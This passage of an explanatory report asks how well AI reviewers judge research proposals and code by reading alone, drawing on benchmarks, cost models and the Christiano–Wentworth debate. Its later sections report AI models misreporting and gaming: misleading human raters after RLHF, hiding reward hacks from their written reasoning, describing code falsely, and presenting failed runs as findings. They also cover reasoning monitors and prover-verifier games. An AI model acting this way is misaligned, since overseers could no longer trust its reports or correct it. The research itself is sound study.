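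In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 play American participants in 70 survey experiments. The effects it predicted had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as good as human forecasters' predictions. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched a group of 119 experts in forecasting a large experiment on emotions and gender, while GPT-3.5 was almost useless. Lehr (2024), however, reports that ChatGPT could simulate known findings but had little success with highly novel data.

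An expanded version of the study by Hewitt and Ashokkumar's group has since appeared in Nature. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. A researcher could use GPT-4 to decide which of several messages to test first, but would recruit far too few participants if she relied on its estimate of the message's effect. Averaging forecasts from people and the model was more accurate than using either alone, which suggests that they made partly different mistakes.

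People's behaviour outside a survey may be harder to predict than their survey answers. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested a system based on language models, using 276 real-world experiments from well-known economics papers. The system predicted 78% of the results correctly but did much worse on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Some of its correct predictions may have come from memory, since the training data may have included descriptions of famous experiments.

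As in machine learning, training on past results has helped. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, fine-tuned models on 2.9 million individual answers from 210 experiments. On studies it had not seen, the best model predicted a spread of answers 26% closer to the real one than before fine-tuning. It also did 13% better than GPT-4o, although it has only 14 billion parameters.

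## Judging whether a research proposal is worth pursuing

Whether a research proposal is worth pursuing depends on how much the question matters, whether the team can answer it in the time available, and whether somebody has answered it already. A laboratory would still have to weigh these when choosing which experiments to fund, even if it could predict every result. Running an experiment doesn't settle whether it was worth pursuing, because it can succeed or fail regardless of how well it was chosen. Researchers therefore have to score a reviewer against other readers' opinions, which often differ.

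### How far experts agree

The best-known measurements of this disagreement concern finished papers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2014 and 2021. Each time, two committees independently reviewed the same 10% or so of submissions, and one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, so if the committees had chosen at random, one would have rejected about three-quarters of the papers the other accepted.

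Low agreement doesn't make each opinion worthless. Suppose two readers each pick the better of two proposals with probability *p*, and make their mistakes independently. They agree with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

If two readers independently pick the better proposal 62% of the time, they agree only 53% of the time, even though each does better than chance. If they agree 77% of the time, each is right about 87% of the time, and a perfect reviewer would score only 87% when graded against one reader's verdicts. The calculation assumes that one proposal really is better, and it fails if readers share a prejudice, since they can then agree without being right.

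Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists rate individual criticisms rather than overall verdicts. The scientists judged whether each of 2,960 criticisms, taken from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, was correct, significant and backed by evidence. On a combined measure, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and the best human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. However, the AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews averaged about nine, which left more room for weak ones. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21.0% of their criticisms, compared with 3.1% for pairs of human reviewers, so a panel of models that agrees may be repeating one opinion.

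### Choosing between AI safety proposals

The figures of 53% and 77% come from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which describes a benchmark built at Anthropic for research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety experiments, three for each of 45 questions. One question was what research would help when defences do well on tests but fail against new attacks in real use. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal had four reviewers, who scored it alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

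Before the discussions, researchers preferred the same proposal 53% of the time. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, and afterwards researchers agreed with members of the other pair 49% of the time. Agreement rose only where a researcher felt strongly confident, from 59% before discussion to 68% after. Each of those figures rests on fewer than 80 comparisons, so part of the rise could be chance. Keeping only proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart raised agreement more, from 68% to 83% for proposals on the same question and from 64% to 79% for proposals on different questions.

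Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from pairs that had both strong confidence after discussion and a gap of two points. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one had appeared in 40 of the 166 candidate pairs. That left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. The researchers estimate that another expert would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time, or 83% for the 50 pairs that another researcher had scored in full. Both figures describe unusually clear cases, and the figure for two ordinary proposals is closer to the original 53%.

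The discussion transcripts, which a language model sorted, also gave some idea of why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know of relevant earlier work. In 23%, they had different expectations about facts that an experiment could in principle settle, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In another 21%, they differed over how much importance, tractability and novelty should count, which no experiment could settle.

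### How the models did

The 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested scored between about 41% and 60%, with Claude Fable 5 at the top. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Fable scored barely above chance, and the other 18 models' scores were consistent with guessing. If all 19 models guessed independently, the best would reach 60% about two times in five.

Some evidence suggests that Fable wasn't just lucky. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it had to score each proposal separately. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% therefore implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. That is low enough to suggest that it was consistently applying a different standard from the researchers.

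The researchers were instructed not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question. The models saw the same instructions, but when both proposals in a pair addressed the same question, 42% of the models' explanations still relied on how well the proposals answered it. The models' accuracy on those pairs rose by 17 points when Baig and colleagues hid the question.

The way the proposals were selected may also have lowered scores. Opus 4.6 generated many more proposals than the researchers saw, and copies of the same model graded them and kept the best. This presumably filtered out most of the weaknesses that Opus could recognise, leaving differences that it, and perhaps similar models, had trouble detecting.

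Showing the models examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. Models given examples often based their guesses on which techniques a particular researcher liked. This is a risk with any answer key made of opinions, because a model can score well by learning the tastes of the people who gave them, in this case ten people.

It's fair to object that neither the researchers nor the models had the means to form a considered opinion. The schedule allowed the researchers about six minutes to read and score each proposal and four to discuss it. The models wrote a few thousand tokens at most and couldn't discuss the proposals with each other. They also couldn't search the literature, which matters when a proposal's value depends on what others have already done. The gap between 60% and 77% is therefore weak evidence of how well either group would do with a day to work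 and access to the literature.

The benchmark can still show whether a model could stand in for a colleague's quick opinion, which is often the only review a long list of ideas gets, and no model could do so on these pairs. Baig and colleagues also want to use the benchmark to test ways of training better judgement, but with margins this wide, it could detect only a large improvement.

### Whether the experiments could test the idea

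Reviewers should find it easier to agree on whether the planned experiments could test a proposal's hypothesis at all. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) put this narrower question to 12 models in *SoundnessBench*. They started from 35,209 submissions to ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, whose reviewers score each paper's soundness separately from its novelty and presentation. They kept papers on which the reviewers were confident and agreed closely. They labeled the 641 papers with an average soundness score of 3 or more as sound and the 458 with 2 or less as unsound, and dropped those in between. A model then turned each paper into a proposal by removing its results.

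Each model judged the proposals twice, once with a standard prompt and once with a strict one that told it to call a proposal unsound unless the idea and the design were clearly strong.

| Model | False acceptance, standard | False rejection, standard | False acceptance, strict | False rejection, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 25.4% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.8% | 5.2% | 5.6% | 81.2% |
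| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% | 2.8% | 27.8% | 33.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.0% | 3.9% | 10.9% | 64.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.0% | 0.6% | 60.7% | 23.9% |
| Average of all 12 | 74.0% | 8.2% | 19.9% | 63.8% |

The strict prompt mostly made the models approve fewer proposals without making them better at telling sound ones from unsound ones. With the standard prompt, they approved 92% of the sound proposals and 74% of the unsound ones, a gap of 18 points. With the strict prompt, they approved 36% and 20%, a gap of 16 points. Opus 4.6 was an exception, with its gap widening from 25 points to 39.

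The models detected obvious faults. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer fitted the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The unsound ICLR papers had subtler problems, and an AI system that looked up related literature still approved about two-thirds of the unsound proposals at its most balanced setting. The newest models in the test, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, date from early 2026, so current ones may do better.

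The ICLR reviewers had read whole papers, so disappointing results may have made the designs seem less sound to them. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals without seeing results, with one researcher per proposal. The models' average false acceptance rate on these proposals was about 65% with either the reviewers' labels or the new ones.

The published scores imply that the experts agreed with the conference reviewers on 260 of the 327 proposals. The experts approved 17 of the 208 that the reviewers had rated unsound (8%) and rejected 50 of the 119 that the reviewers had rated sound (42%). On the same proposals, GPT-5.4 with the standard prompt rejected a similar share of the sound ones (44%) but approved 27% of the unsound ones. The experts were clearly better at spotting weak designs, though a few may have recognised papers they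 had already read. They rejected many of the sound designs perhaps because the shortened proposals left out reassuring details that the conference reviewers could see in the full papers.

### The same ideas before and after the work

Two studies by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto at Stanford University are the most direct test of what happens to reviewers' opinions of a research proposal once somebody does the research. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), they recruited more than 100 researchers in language processing. Some wrote research ideas, and others rated these and a language model's ideas without knowing the source. On average, the raters scored the model's ideas 5.6 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.8. They rated the model's ideas slightly less feasible.

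For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each carried out one of the ideas, assigned at random. Each spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a four-page paper. Other experts then rated the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from. Ratings of the model's ideas fell significantly more than ratings of the human ideas for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The model's earlier lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many of the measures.

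The larger drop for the model's ideas suggests that they had looked better on paper than they were. Random assignment strengthens this interpretation, because if the researchers had carried out only the most highly rated ideas, the ratings would probably have dropped anyway, since some of those ideas would have been chosen only thanks to a generous reviewer. Ho and colleagues take the two studies as a sign that there may be a built-in limit to how well reviewers can judge a proposal, because some strengths and weaknesses appear only when someone runs the experiments.

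The second set of ratings is still opinion, although better informed. The drop in novelty scores is odd, because carrying out an idea doesn't change how new it is. The work may have revealed that an impressive description referred to a familiar technique, or disappointing results may have led reviewers to lower their other ratings. The studies used a model from 2024 and only 43 projects, so they are weak evidence about the quality of ideas from current models, but better evidence that experts can misjudge which ideas will still seem good once carried out.

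### Preferring one's own work

A model that helps choose research will often have to compare its own proposal with a person's. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and that the models preferred their own output to better work by people.

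*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an earlier account of the same series of tests, suggests what such a preference could let through. It reports that models could propose promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could carry out. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

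Better models may still be biased towards their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce this bias and sometimes made it worse.

Yet Bansal and colleagues saw no sign of such a bias when models forecast the scores of machine-learning ideas, including some of the models' own. This may be because predicting a number depends less on taste than deciding which of two pieces of work is better. It may also be because AI models had proposed all of the ideas, so a general preference for how models think and write would have raised every forecast equally and gone unnoticed. At Epoch the alternative was human work, so the same preference would have looked like self-preference. To test this, each model could compare a person's work with another model's. If it favoured the other model about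 as often as it favours itself, the bias would be towards AI work in general.

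## Which tasks can be judged by reading alone

Models catch about 99% of the known bugs in short programs, but they choose between research proposals barely better than chance. Five properties of a task seem to explain most of the difference, and a task may have only some of them.

### What a reader needs

A reviewer can reliably judge a proposal by reading alone only if the text and the context available to her determine the outcome. If the proposal would work in one situation and fail in another, and both fit everything she can see, reading more carefully won't tell her which one she is in. Suppose a patch calls an outside library whose source she doesn't have, and such calls work 70% of the time. The best she can do is approve every such patch and be wrong about 30% of them. More context can raise the accuracy she can reach. When Bansal and colleagues hid the edited code and showed models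 only a description of each machine-learning idea, the three strongest models made worse forecasts, though most of the differences were within the margin of error.

Chance also limits accuracy. Suppose a change improves a model's score by 0.1 points on average, but scores from identical training runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.2. A single run will show an improvement only 69% of the time, so a forecaster who knew the true effect would still seem wrong in almost a third of cases.

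Each step has to be small enough to follow, because even rare mistakes add up over a long sequence, as they did in the grid world. Writing out the state after every step, as the best Blocksworld reviewers did, lets a second reader check step 30 without redoing the first 29.

Reviewers also need a written definition of success. Ugare and Chandra give the example of a developer who assumes that a year field will only hold positive numbers but never says so. A reviewer who reads the code correctly could then reject a patch for mishandling negative years, even though the task doesn't require handling them.

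Finally, checking the work has to take less effort than producing it, or the reviewer might as well do the job herself. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* offers sudoku as an example. Solving a puzzle means trying many candidates, while checking a finished grid only means looking over 27 rows, columns and boxes. Wei's other example is a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to build, though people can quickly see that it works by using it. Reading its code could take months, so a task that is easy to check can still be a bad candidate for judgement by reading.

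### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1951, Henry Gordon Rice showed that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no general procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it behaves that way. People sometimes cite this as proof that nobody can judge programs by reading them, but the theorem covers only questions about what a program does, such as whether it ever returns zero. Questions about its text, such as whether it contains a loop, remain easy.

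The proof turns any such procedure into a solution to the halting problem, the question of whether a program will eventually stop. Suppose a procedure could recognise every program that computes squares. To find out whether a program `a` stops on an input `i`, build this one:

```
def t(n):
    a(i)
    return n * n
```

If `a` stops on `i`, then `t` returns the square of `n`, and if `a` runs forever, `t` never returns. We could therefore use the procedure for recognising squares to determine whether `a` stops on `i`, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs and inputs.

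The theorem rules out a method that always gives an answer, is always right, and works on every program. A method that sometimes answers "don't know" is still possible, and a reviewer can still choose to accept only programs written in a form she can check. The theorem also doesn't show that any particular program is impossible to judge. For example, anyone can see that a program will stop if it has no loops or recursive calls and doesn't call code that has them. Nor is the theorem a reason to prefer running a program to reading it, because a program still running after an hour may stop a minute later.

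Models do well on the halting problem in practice. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models could predict if a program stops on all inputs, using 2,328 C programs from a competition for verification tools. GPT-5 had an F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms, of 0.98 on the programs that stop and 0.97 on those that can run forever. Scores fell as programs got longer, and GPT-5's errors were concentrated in programs that run several threads at once.

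GPT-5's reasons were much weaker than its verdicts. When a program could run forever, the model also had to describe the endless path in a form that a checking tool could confirm. It did this for only 41% of the endless programs it had correctly identified. Sultan and colleagues then tried an easier format, in which the model had to give the inputs that make the program run forever. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly the right inputs 87% of the time on 40 short programs with simple conditions, and 77% of the time on 40 others whose conditions involved products and squares. Its mistakes on the second set included finding only some of the inputs. These models date from 2025, so newer ones may give better reasons.

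### The dispute over checking and producing

Paul Christiano, who proposed approval-directed agents, thinks that checking work is much easier than producing it in nearly every field of research and development. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that this intuition comes from a special group of problems. The class NP contains problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe that some of them are far harder to solve than to check. But problems in NP are selected for being easy to check, so they are poor evidence about problems in general. Wentworth's counterexample is the halting problem, since it is easy to write a program that stops but no method can check whether every program does.

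Christiano replied that this compares making an easy example with judging a hard one. Anyone can make a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A pile of 6.0000001 inches would be very hard to judge, but whoever requested it can ask for a taller one. Similarly, a reviewer who can't tell whether a program will stop can send it back.

That works when the reviewer knows she is unsure. Wentworth is more worried about proposals that look right but are wrong, especially if their author is searching for something that will fool her. She has to consider every input, because one missed flaw is enough for the author to succeed. Wentworth thinks reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything.

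Christiano agrees that checking arbitrary software for security holes is much harder than writing secure software. He proposes having other AI systems look for the holes, because a correct claim that one exists is usually easy to confirm. He also thinks delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching each deception.

Christiano and Wentworth disagree about whether a reviewer will recognise a serious flaw once somebody points it out. Christiano looked at entries to a contest for malicious C programs that seem innocent, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly when shown them. Wentworth expects that reviewers wouldn't recognise some flaws even then, and notes that people would seldom hear about such cases. Christiano answers that researchers can look for flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm. In software, they can also settle an argument about a vulnerability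 by attacking the program.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth extends his argument to ordinary purchases. He can't write down what would make a refrigerator the best one for him, so he couldn't check a proof that it was. He believes most things in his house have flaws that he would pay to remove if he knew what to look for. Rohin Shah, the MONA researcher, objected that this shows only that checking is hard. To show that checking is harder than producing, Shah said, Wentworth would have to argue that building a better refrigerator is easier than noticing the flaws in this one. Wentworth holds that a single property can be enough to make delegation fail, if it is hard to check and people's survival depends on it. Whether an AI is deceiving its developers might be such a property.

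Shah is right about the comparison, but a reviewer who must approve or reject a proposal needs it to be easy enough for her to check, however hard it was to produce. Several of Christiano's examples also assume that she can do more than read. He is most confident that a computer chip is easier to check than to build when the reviewer can experiment on it, and that software is easier to check than to write when she can use it.

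The experiments with code give some support to both Wentworth and Christiano. Zietsman's reviewers missed errors because they didn't know the conventions of aviation or medical coding, which is the kind of ignorance that concerns Wentworth. When Farrag's models correctly rejected a program, their explanations nearly always identified the fault, as Christiano would hope. But critics also invent faults, as GLM-5 did for nearly all the repaired programs in He and colleagues' study.

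### What an imperfect score is worth

A reviewer who is often wrong can still be useful for choosing among many proposals. Measure both the reviewer's scores and the real outcomes in standard deviations from their averages, and let *r* be the correlation between them. If both follow normal distributions, a proposal with score *s* has an expected outcome of *rs*. Let *mₙ* be the average value of the highest of *n* scores. Choosing the proposal with the highest score then gives an expected gain of

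*G* = *r mₙ*

A perfect reviewer has *r* = 1 and gains *mₙ*, so an imperfect reviewer gains *r* times as much. For ten proposals, *mₙ* is 1.54, so a reviewer with *r* = 0.7 gains 0.7 × 1.54 = 1.08 standard deviations. This is slightly more than a perfect reviewer gains when choosing among four proposals.

Bansal and colleagues use this formula to interpret their forecasts of machine-learning experiments, taking *r* as the square root of *R*². The idea Claude Opus 5.5 ranks highest should achieve about 70% of the best idea's gain, and Kimi K3's top choice about 36%. To match the gain from Opus's choice among ten ideas, Kimi would have to choose among more than 400. These gains are measured against the average idea, which may be worse than changing nothing.

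Running a few proposals recovers much of the gain lost by judging them from reading alone. If someone runs the two highest-scoring proposals out of ten and keeps the better one, the expected gain rises from 1.08 to about 1.34, assuming each run shows the true outcome.

The formula stops working when an AI writes its proposals to get a high score. With *r* = 0.7, a score is roughly

*S* = 0.7*Y* + 0.71*E*

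where *Y* is the real outcome and *E* is the reviewer's error, both in standard deviations. A proposal can score higher by being better or by exploiting the error, and training rewards the two almost equally. If the error is easier to exploit, scores will rise while outcomes stay the same.

Even without deception, filtering proposals by a score makes the score less informative about those that remain. Suppose the AI submits only proposals that would have been in the top tenth by the reviewer's own scores. These proposals differ mainly in ways the reviewer can't see, and under the same assumptions the correlation falls from 0.7 to about 0.37. With further training it can fall below zero, as it did for Lin and colleagues' predictor when its records stayed the same.

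### When reading costs less than running

Whether to read or run also depends on what mistakes cost. The comparison needs seven quantities:

- *p*, the share of proposals that are wrong
- *b*, the reviewer's false acceptance rate
- *a*, the reviewer's false rejection rate
- *L*, the loss from each wrong proposal that goes ahead
- *V*, the value lost with each good proposal that the reviewer rejects
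- *c*, the cost of a run
- *H*, the harm done by running a wrong proposal

Mistakes in reading cost *pbL* + (1 − *p*)*aV* per proposal on average. Running everything costs *c* + *pH*, if a run always gives the right verdict. Ignoring the cost of the reading itself, reading wins when

*pbL* + (1 − *p*)*aV* < *c* + *pH*

The next table works through three cases, using error rates from Farrag for short programs, from Claude Opus 4.8 on He and colleagues' long patches, and from Claude Code's auto mode. The other figures are invented.

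| | Short function with tests | Long patch | Command on a live system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share wrong, *p* | 10% | 30% | 0.5% |
| False acceptance, *b* | 1% | 57% | 17% |
| False rejection, *a* | 3.7% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Loss from a wrong proposal, *L* | $1,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Value of a good one, *V* | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Cost of a run, *c* | $0.50 | $20 | $0 |
| Harm from a bad run, *H* | $0 | $0 | $10,000 |
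| **Cost of reading** | $2.67 | $173 | $8.70 |
| **Cost of running** | $0.50 | $20 | $50 |

Reading is very accurate for the short function, but running it is still the better choice because it costs so little. If there were no tests and writing some took $25 of a developer's time, reading would be better. For the long patch, the false acceptance rate would have to fall from 57% to about 6% for reading to break even with running. For the live command, reading is better even if the run itself is free and the reviewer misses one dangerous command in six, because running a dangerous command does the damage the review is meant to prevent.

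Real tests are imperfect. If they missed a fifth of the wrong patches, running the patches would cost another $60 per patch, which is still far less than the cost of reading. A failed run may also leave people unsure what went wrong. Wentworth imagines a product whose parts are made by a hundred workers and which fails if any part is faulty. When it fails, a worker can't tell whether his part was to blame.

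When experiments are expensive, a team can also have the reviewer read every proposal and run only the ones it approves. Opus 5.5 predicted the right direction for 82% of the machine-learning ideas, and about 57% of the ideas failed to improve the score. If it misjudged good and bad ideas at the same rate, it would reject about 54% of all ideas and lose 18% of the good ones. Filtering would then save money as long as a good idea was worth less than about seven times the cost of a run.

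A well-calibrated reviewer can do better by deciding case by case which patches to test. With the costs in the long-patch example, she should approve a patch without running it only if the chance that it is wrong is below 2%, and reject it without running it only if that chance is above 60%. She should test everything in between. The competition that supplied Sultan and colleagues' programs uses scoring that creates a similar threshold. A correct verdict that a program stops earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 32, and "unknown" scores zero, so a reviewer should answer that a program stops only when at least 94% sure.

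These calculations all use error rates measured before any training on the reviewer's verdicts. A team that trains on those verdicts should measure *b* again afterwards, because otherwise it may judge actions by reading them when it should run them.

### Task types compared

The percentages below measure different things, so they show roughly which tasks can be judged by reading but don't rank them exactly. Guessing would score 50% on the patches and the pairs of research proposals, and much less on the laboratory questions.

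| Task | What a reader can know | Best current accuracy | What running adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short program with a written requirement | What the code does, but not conventions that nobody wrote down | 99% of known bugs caught, 3.7% of correct programs rejected (Farrag) | A test of the suspected bug and the proposed fix |
| Patch, with the official fix and tests to read | Most of the relevant behaviour, except in libraries without source code | 93% (Ugare and Chandra) | The behaviour of those libraries and of code the reader didn't trace |
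| Patch without the official fix | The code, but not every effect on the rest of the system | About 70%, with roughly half of wrong patches approved (He and colleagues) | Failures that the tests happen to cover |
| Plan with complete rules | Every precondition and effect | 98% at predicting where a list of moves ends (Malek and colleagues) | Nothing, if the rules are right |
| Click in an application | The current screen, but not always how the application will respond | About 89% agreement with experts (*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*) | The next screen, perhaps too late to undo the click |
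| Machine-learning experiment | The code and earlier results, but not the effects of chance | Right direction for 82% of ideas (Bansal and colleagues) | The size of the effect, and with repeated runs, how much was luck |
| Laboratory experiment | The description, but not impurities or differences between batches | 26% of questions, compared with about 20% for experts (Sehwag and colleagues) | Most of the answer |
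| Research proposal | The idea and the plan, but not how the work will turn out | 60% agreement with experts, who agree with each other an estimated 77% of the time (Baig and colleagues) | Whether the idea works, but not whether it was worth trying |

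## Training models to write proposals that a reader can check

Reviewers' accuracy depends partly on how the AI writes its proposals. Readers can't confirm a correct program if its code is too tangled, and most may approve a wrong one if it looks tidy enough. Training can make either problem more common, and training on people's approval seems to make a model more likely to write wrong proposals that look right.

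### Learning to convince people of wrong answers

Developers train many chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to get high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how this training affects the people who check the answers. The models in the study were small, with about seven billion parameters each, and are now old.

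In a reading task, the model was given a long passage and a question with two possible answers, and it argued for the answer it chose. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, the model wrote Python solutions to difficult coding problems, and students had ten minutes to judge each program. In a pilot study, such raters had written two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the benchmark's two easiest tests. This reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as the raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

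After the model was trained, raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of its answers, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The table shows the false acceptance rates for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions | Ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
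| Reading questions | General preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | The two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's and wrote slightly more tests, so they did not become careless.

In the reading task, the original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained model argued consistently for its wrong answers, and raters found its invented evidence more convincing. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so raters gave up on following the logic and relied on tests, but the model had learned to pass simple ones. One of its programs passed every test that the raters wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's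 tests, but raters could easily find its mistake because the code was clearly laid out.

Raters could run the code, so the programming result doesn't measure reading alone. It still suggests that unreadable code is a problem even for reviewers who can test it, because they can then find mistakes only by testing.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for answers that were actually correct. Those models improved at the tasks and misled raters far less often when they were wrong, so the problem came mainly from the approval signal, not from reinforcement learning itself. The researchers also tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. A similar probe could detect flawed code almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but probing did little better than guessing on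 the models whose training had unintentionally taught them to mislead people.

### Reasoning that stops mentioning shortcuts

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they act, and a reviewer may read the reasoning as well as the proposal. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally extended to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

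During the run, features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while words about hacking became 61% less common. The model left 11.2% of its hacks unmentioned at the start and 36.4% at the end. If the features are a fair measure of how often the model hacked, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 = 4.1). Someone monitoring the model by searching its reasoning for such words would have thought its behaviour was improving.

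In a comparable run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. Google cites the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Training can make a model's reasoning misleading even when no penalty targets the reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026) describes openly available models that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. In runs that included a common penalty for drifting too far from the original model's way of writing, the models cheated while their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. The penalty may have preserved the original model's honest-sounding prose while the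 reward changed what the model did.

A model's account of its finished work can also mislead a reader. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks designed to tempt models into cheating. Its explanations looked so honest that the automatic grader's cheating flags at first seemed wrong. But the model had claimed to use slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the difference changed what the solution did. The tests took only a couple of days and don't show what in the model's training led to the false descriptions. A reviewer could have caught the false descriptions by comparing each number with the code, which is easier when an explanation makes specific claims.

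### Prover-verifier games

In a prover-verifier game, developers train the reviewer alongside the model, on the most deceptive work the model can produce, instead of rewarding the model for pleasing a fixed reviewer. Cem Anil and colleagues proposed a version for neural networks in 2021. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried it at OpenAI on school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024).

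A large model, the prover, is trained to write solutions that a smaller model, the verifier, will accept. The solutions must be correct when the prover plays a helpful role and wrong when it plays a sneaky one. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. As the verifier improves, the helpful prover has to write in a way that the sneaky prover can't easily imitate.

Let *c*(*x*, *z*) be 1 if solution *z* to problem *x* is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let *v*(*x*, *z*) be the verifier's score, from 0 to 1. The helpful prover answers problem *x* with *h*(*x*), and a sneaky prover answers with *s*(*x*). The helpful prover's work is perfectly checkable if two conditions hold:

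- **Completeness:** for every problem *x*, *c*(*x*, *h*(*x*)) = 1 and *v*(*x*, *h*(*x*)) = 1.
- **Soundness:** for every problem *x* and every sneaky prover *s*, if *c*(*x*, *s*(*x*)) = 0, then *v*(*x*, *s*(*x*)) = 0.

Completeness fails if the helpful prover gets a problem wrong or the verifier rejects its correct solution. Soundness fails if the verifier accepts any incorrect solution. Soundness only covers sneaky provers of the same kind as the helpful one, so it may not hold against a more capable model.

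The reward *r*(*v*, *q*) depends on the verifier's score and on whether the prover did its job. The helpful prover does its job (*q* = 1) by being correct and the sneaky prover by being wrong. The theory makes two demands:

*r*(*v*₁, 1) > *r*(*v*₂, 0) for all scores *v*₁ and *v*₂

*r*(*v*₁, 1) > *r*(*v*₂, 1) whenever *v*₁ > *v*₂

A prover always gets more reward for doing its job than for failing at it, and among solutions that do the job, more convincing ones get more reward. Kirchner and colleagues prove that if the provers can be any function from problems to solutions, a stable outcome of this game is one in which both conditions hold. "Stable" means neither side gains by changing its strategy, given that the verifier commits to one first. Real language models can't represent every function, and nothing guarantees that training will find a stable outcome.

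### One round of training

A round begins with the verifier. The researchers gave it equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, and trained it to score the correct ones higher. For a correct solution *z*⁺ and a wrong solution *z*⁻ to the same problem, the main part of the loss, which training tries to reduce, is

−log *σ*(*V*(*x*, *z*⁺) − *V*(*x*, *z*⁻)), where *σ*(*u*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᵘ)

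Here *V* is a score that can be any number. The loss is 0.13 if the correct solution scores two points higher than the wrong one, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower.

The prover then trains on a separate set of problems. Its instructions tell it either to explain the solution or to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer. It writes a batch of solutions to each problem, and the researchers subtract the batch's average score from each solution's score. A solution with a below-average score earns −1. Otherwise it earns its adjusted score if the prover did its job, and minus that score if it didn't. With invented scores for a batch of four, the rewards would be:

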